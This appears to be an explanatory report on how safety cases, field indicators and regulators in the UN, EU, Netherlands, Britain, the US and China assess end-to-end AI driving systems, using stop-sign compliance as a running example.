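Wayve and Warwick are also partners in DriveSafeAI, a £1.9 million research project. Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI* says the project's methods will apply to any system that uses AI, including fully end-to-end ones. Connected Automated Driving's *Building confidence in AI-based AV ecosystem* lists the project's four subjects as scenario generation, architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation, and says the methods are promised for publication.

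*Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (University of Warwick, 2025) describes OASISS, a three-step framework for checking datasets. The first step is to check whether the training and test data cover the conditions the car may meet. A car that will operate in London needs snowy scenarios even if it isn't designed for snow, because it occasionally snows there. The second step is to check whether conditions such as rain appear in the data about as often as they do locally. In the third, the developer can explain why the car is safe despite any gaps. The university claims that OASISS will determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough for the road. That claim is too strong, because a network can learn the wrong cue even from well-chosen data.

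In an undated job advertisement, Wayve seeks a principal safety case engineer who will work independently of the engineering and product teams to define the top claims and evidence for its robotaxi and driver-assistance products. Wayve lists as one sign of success that "a clear and credible safety case architecture exists" for its first products. This suggests that the architecture was unfinished when Wayve wrote the advertisement, but it doesn't show how much already existed.

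None of these documents reports how often a Wayve car runs a stop sign. Published research on end-to-end driving also lacks such figures. Guan and colleagues conclude that the public evidence still consists mostly of benchmark results rather than safety certificates for cars on the road.

### Confirmation bias and independent assessment

People who write a safety case usually want the car to pass. If they search for evidence that it stops at stop signs, they will find thousands of examples. Looking for defeaters means trying to find a stop sign that the car will run. An engineer doing this might try a portable sign at dusk on the first day. If a serious search finds nothing, that is much better evidence than a thousand more ordinary stops.

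The developer's staff may still overlook defeaters because they share the assumptions behind the design. AMLAS therefore asks for more independence as the danger increases, up to separate teams or organisations. By this measure, Wayve's safety case engineer has some independence from the developers, and Waymo's Safety Board may too, but both work for companies that want to release the product.

Koopman, the principal author of UL 4600, has long argued that developers should follow the industry's safety standards and accept independent checks instead of asking the public to trust them. He was also an early sceptic of learned driving. Automotive IQ's *Intelligently developing and testing the AI safety case* quotes him as saying, "You can't just assume this stuff is going to work." The article adds that requirements for machine learning are almost impossible to write.

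Developers have given partial answers, though not in direct reply to Koopman. Waymo says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for release, and that it publishes its approach to help form that consensus. Waymo (2023) also offers its method as a way to compare companies' safety frameworks. Chen and colleagues argue that a developer of end-to-end driving can't rely on standards alone, because validated standards for such new technology don't yet exist.

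These are reasonable reasons not to treat any one standard as a sufficient test, but they don't explain why an outside assessor couldn't examine a company's existing safety case. The objection about requirements is also weaker for stop signs than for driving in general, since the stopping requirement can be written as one formula and a few difficult definitions.

### Field indicators

An assumption in the safety case can be true at release but false six months later, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt.

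For the stop-sign case, a useful indicator is how often the guard stops a car because the network was about to run a sign. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 50 signs a day has 50,000 encounters a day. If the network fails at most once in 100,000 encounters, the guard should intervene on average no more than about once every two days. Even at that maximum rate, five or more interventions in one day would happen by chance only about once in 16 years, so five is a sensible threshold. If an update made the network ten times worse than that, the indicator would have a 56 percent chance of reaching the threshold on the first day. The crash record might not show the change for months, because the guard would prevent most of the violations.

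This indicator can't detect signs that both the network and the guard miss. To find those, the developer can compare the cars' recorded speeds with the city's list of stop signs and look for junctions where a car didn't stop. Temporary signs aren't on the list, so people would have to review a sample of video from roadworks. Complaints and police citations also help, but they come late and cover few violations.

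Other indicators check assumptions about the ODD. If the safety case assumes that branches hide 1 percent of signs, but camera data show that they hide 3 percent in summer, the estimated failure rate is too low, even if the car hasn't yet run a stop sign. Chen and colleagues include this kind of monitoring in their framework, along with updates to the safety case when the car changes.

An indicator is useful only if the developer has decided in advance what to do when it crosses its threshold. The rule might be that if the guard intervenes five times in a day, the developer restores the previous software that night and withdraws the claim until engineers have found the cause. If managers choose the response afterwards, they may be tempted to raise the threshold instead.

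## What authorities require before release

A vehicle authority can hold a company to thresholds set in advance only if the law lets the authority see the safety case and act on it. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that its cars meet federal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. Lawmakers wrote both systems for cars with a licensed driver, so the older rules cover brakes, lights and seat belts but not whether the car stops at a stop sign.

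### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They apply to Level 3 and above and exclude supervised driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted twice on identical rules because the rules fall under two treaties with different members.

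Under the 1958 treaty, which covers the EU, Japan and Britain among others, the rules are called UN Regulation No. 185. Once one member country has approved a car, the maker can sell it in the others without another check. The United Nations (2026) said in a notice on 30 July that the regulation will not bind members that object or opt out. Under the 1998 treaty, which includes the United States, Canada and China, the same rules are a non-binding template, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), and each country decides whether to write them into its own law. The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules expected them to enter into force in January 2027, so as of December 2026 no authority can yet approve a car under Regulation No. 185.

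A manufacturer that wants approval will need:

- **An audited safety management system.** This is the set of procedures by which a company finds hazards, decides on releases and responds to faults. UN News (2026) says it must cover the system's full life cycle.
- **Tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads.** The manufacturer must also show that its test tools are credible, for example by comparing the simulator with the road.
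- **A safety case.**
- **Monitoring after release**, with reports of serious events to the authority.

The type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the 1958 version. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* lists obeying traffic rules as a performance requirement. A car that regularly failed to stop at stop signs would therefore be rejected, even if it never hit anyone.

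The regulation does not set a number of stop signs that a car must pass. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A draft guidance paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and does not presume that any one method of comparison is best. One company might compare crash rates, while another might have examiners judge recorded drives.

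This freedom suits an end-to-end network, because the manufacturer doesn't have to divide it into parts. But two authorities could disagree about whether the same 300,000 failure-free encounters were independent. Since the 1958 members accept each other's approvals, a manufacturer could apply to the authority that is easier to satisfy. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed more uniform audits for a second phase of the rules, along with an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The recovery plan is particularly relevant to learned driving, since every car with the same weights has the same faults.

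Rule-makers have the same trouble with definitions as engineers who write stopping formulas. In May 2026, the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The experts who reviewed the proposal put off a decision after some questioned whether a car should then have to respond to insects.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

A car that a driver must supervise needs a different approval in Europe. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted one for Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, the first in Europe. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving there.

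#### Legal basis

The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) gives the legal basis as UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. The regulation is only part of the legal basis. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a set of slides from RDW, explains that end-to-end systems may not meet all of its requirements, because some set specific limits on behaviour by which an end-to-end system "sometimes cannot practically be bound". The usual tests also assume that a car does the same thing each time, which is not true of at least some research systems. One of the networks that Li and colleagues tested produced four different outcomes in five identical runs.

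The slides don't name Tesla, but they describe the way round the problem. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law lets an authority exempt new technology from rules it can't meet. The manufacturer must explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules, describe how the car will be at least as safe as the rules would make it, and present test results that prove this. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, says the Dutch approval started an EU procedure for new technologies.

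The exemption may be large. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter from a European road-safety group, says the system appears to go beyond even the amendments to Regulation 171 that were then pending.

#### Evidence examined

RDW studied FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 test runs by RDW, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW staff compared those data with data from recent Teslas without the system, checked how Tesla had collected them, and independently reviewed Tesla's statistics. Gouweleeuw and Mostert's outline of the approval process also includes an audit of the company, an assessment of its simulator and a "driving behaviour exam".

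This is far more outside checking than any published safety case for an end-to-end car has had, but it is still weak evidence about serious crashes. At the human crash rate Waymo uses for Austin, drivers would have about 0.2 serious crashes in 1.8 million kilometres, so even if the system had none, that would show almost nothing about its serious crash rate. The testing could show much more about frequent errors, such as rolling through stop signs, but RDW hasn't published violation rates. It says it can't always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval.

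RDW normally requires reports at least once a year, but for now it wants monthly reports from Tesla. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the Austin rate, we would expect about 2.5 serious crashes over that distance, so a clean record is mildly encouraging. But RDW doesn't define "relevant incident", and Dutch roads differ from those in Texas.

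RDW says that European cars run different software from American ones and that the two versions aren't comparable, so the American record can't supply the missing evidence. For the same reason, critics can't simply use the crashes in NHTSA's investigations as evidence against the Dutch cars.

#### Why this does not approve driverless use

In its April statement, RDW wrote that the system was safer than other driver-assistance systems. The later explanation says "at least as safe". Both give the same reason, that the car monitors its driver continuously and strictly. If the driver looks away for too long, the car warns them and eventually locks the system for a while.

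RDW's conclusion therefore applies to the network and an attentive driver together. Like Tesla's supervised miles in America, it doesn't show how often the network would fail alone. A driverless Tesla would need approval under other rules, such as Regulation 185 or the EU's existing law on fully automated vehicles. Under the EU law, the European Commission requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

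#### The vote in Brussels

The Dutch approval is valid only in the Netherlands unless other countries recognise it. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) counts eleven EU countries that have done so, most recently Italy on 19 November. A committee of member states will discuss EU-wide approval on 15 December and may vote. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The twelve countries that already allow the system, including the Netherlands, have 28.6 percent. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4 percent, just short of both thresholds.

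Speeding has been one of the main objections. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that Sweden's transport administration opposed a setting that lets drivers make the car exceed the speed limit. Tesla agreed with Germany to reduce the maximum from 50 percent over the limit to 10 percent. TechCentral.ie also says that France won't authorise the system as it stands, while Tesla Mag says the French government has not announced a position. Grassi writes in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* that the national approvals will lapse if the EU rejects the system.

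### Whether European regulators will accept end-to-end AI

In September 2025, Christian Senger, who heads Volkswagen's autonomous driving business, told a reporter that European regulators "will not accept end-to-end AI". His reason, quoted in Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*, was that a company can't launch a fully end-to-end service if it "can't prove how this system really works".

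Senger's prediction was about a robotaxi service. The Dutch regulator RDW's approval of Tesla's system seven months later does not test it, because that approval requires a driver in the seat. The approval does seem to contradict the prediction's literal wording, since Tesla's system is end-to-end if its European software resembles the American software that Elluswamy describes. RDW's officials have also set out a procedure for other systems of this kind.

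RDW states in its slides that end-to-end technology "cannot fully fulfil" the current framework, which is why it needs an exemption. Article 39 requires evidence of equivalent safety, and Regulation 185 requires evidence that the car drives at least as well as a careful person. Neither requires an explanation of how the network reached each decision, though a manufacturer that can't explain a failure will find it harder to defend its safety case.

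Senger also has a product to sell. Volkswagen's robotaxis use Mobileye's system, which combines learned and rule-based driving, and he was contrasting it with those of competitors such as Wayve. He wanted to be able to tell regulators that the vans are "better than a human". Wayve could make the same argument with the same kind of evidence.

### Britain's Act and the London service

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Ministers must also publish safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

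A car that often ran stop signs at empty junctions would probably fail the legal part of the test, whatever its crash record. The Act doesn't give a number for an acceptably low risk, so an assessor would have to justify any threshold, whether one violation in 100,000 signs or one in a million.

Authorisation isn't available yet. In 2025, the British government said it would start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a smaller part, permits for automated passenger services, so that companies could begin trials. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the permit scheme, which opened on 15 May 2026. A permit can allow a taxi-like service with nobody at the wheel.

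Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September without such a permit. Wayve (2026) says the rides are supervised and cover all of London except the airports. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, under the same law as ordinary minicabs. That law requires a licensed driver in the driver's seat who is ready to intervene and legally responsible for the whole journey. Popa found that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

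Popa calls the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical". The private-hire route does legally require a driver, but that doesn't explain why the companies chose it. They may have wanted to start before the permit process was finished, or they may not have been ready to run without a driver. A private-hire licence isn't evidence that Transport for London has assessed Wayve's network as a driver. The service can still produce evidence for a later permit if Wayve records when its drivers intervene and works out what the car would have done otherwise.

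### Self-certification in the United States

US federal law does not require software to pass a driving test. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which deal with equipment and crash protection. A car can therefore meet every braking standard even if its software never brakes for a stop sign. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 of these standards apply to vehicles with automated driving systems. This work is needed because a standard may assume, for example, that the vehicle has a brake pedal.

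The person supervising a Tesla has had to pass a state driving test, but the software has not. States can set their own conditions. California requires permits for testing and for driverless service, and in 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that would require a safety case as part of the application.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement in force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) listed "submission of a valid Safety Case" among the contents of the draft UN rules and asked the public whether the rules would conflict with American standards or slow innovation. The United States voted for the rules in June. It must now consider adopting them, but it can decline if it gives the UN its reasons in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety management systems among the possible chapters and says the comment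 period runs until 31 July 2027, so a final version will not come soon.

The United States does not require federal approval before release, but NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterward. Supporters of this system argue that it lets companies collect evidence that no approval test could supply. Waymo's driverless record, the largest public one of its kind, was built under this system.

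The argument against releasing cars without pre-approval is that the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Finding frequent faults doesn't take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. An examiner could probably find out within a few weeks that a car runs one stop sign in 100. Because pre-approval works well for frequent faults but poorly for rare ones, an authority has good reason to require both an examination before release and reports afterwards, as the UN rules do.

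### China's draft standard

China helped lead the drafting of the UN rules and is preparing a stricter version for its own market. Qianlong's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that by late June the industry ministry had drafted a mandatory national standard for automated driving and submitted it for approval. The ministry says the standard covers all the core technical content of the UN rules and adds more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, and for training and informing users. The government was also continuing pilot schemes that approve particular vehicles for production and for use on public roads.

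The UN rules and the Chinese draft differ most in testing. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer chooses many of the test scenarios, and the authority then reviews the manufacturer's analysis. The Chinese draft adds a uniform set of test scenarios. China has also presented the UN with a method for checking compliance with traffic law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* summarises the method as 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria. Testers apply them in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads.

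A common examination lets authorities compare companies, which is not possible when each submits its own safety case. It also prevents a manufacturer from leaving out the scenarios its car handles worst. However, developers can train a network on scenarios they know in advance, just as they can tune it to pass a list of old failures. A car might stop at every stop sign in the official test but miss a portable one at roadworks. Examiners could reduce the problem by keeping the exact positions, lighting and traffic secret and changing them for each test.

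### Whether any authority requires a rule in code

| Regime | Evidence demanded | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Audited safety management system, credible tests, safety case, reports after release | Type-approval authority | Adopted, with entry into force expected in January 2027 |
| EU Article 39, as used for supervised driving | Reasons for an exemption, and tests showing at least equivalent safety | National authority, then a committee of member states | Twelve countries allow Tesla's system; EU vote possible on 15 December |
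| British self-driving authorisation | Ability to drive safely and legally, judged against a careful and competent driver | Government | Planned for the second half of 2027; passenger permits available since 15 May |
| British private-hire licence | A licensed vehicle and a licensed human driver | Transport for London | Used by Wayve and Uber |
| US federal law | Manufacturer's own certification to equipment standards; no safety case | NHTSA, after release | In force; guidance on automated driving is voluntary |
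| China's draft standard | Detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, with uniform test scenarios | Government | Drafted and awaiting approval in late June |

None of these regimes requires developers to write driving rules in code. The UN rules and the British Act require the car to obey traffic law and leave the method to the manufacturer. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick calls the UN approach technology neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The Chinese criteria also concern how the car behaves, so a tester could apply them to a network or a modular stack.

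Regulation 171 limits what a supervised car may do in particular manoeuvres. The limits apply to the car's movements, and a network could in principle learn to stay within them. A manufacturer that can't show that its network does so must either apply for an exemption, as described in the RDW slides, or add hand-written code that enforces the limits.

A written limit makes an authority's work easier. Under Tesla's agreement with Germany, the driver can no longer set the car to exceed the speed limit by more than 10 percent, and an assessor can check the maximum setting in minutes. An authority could demand something similar for stop signs, such as a guard that blocks any path across the line until the car has stopped completely. The authority would then have to test how often the guard fails to detect the sign.
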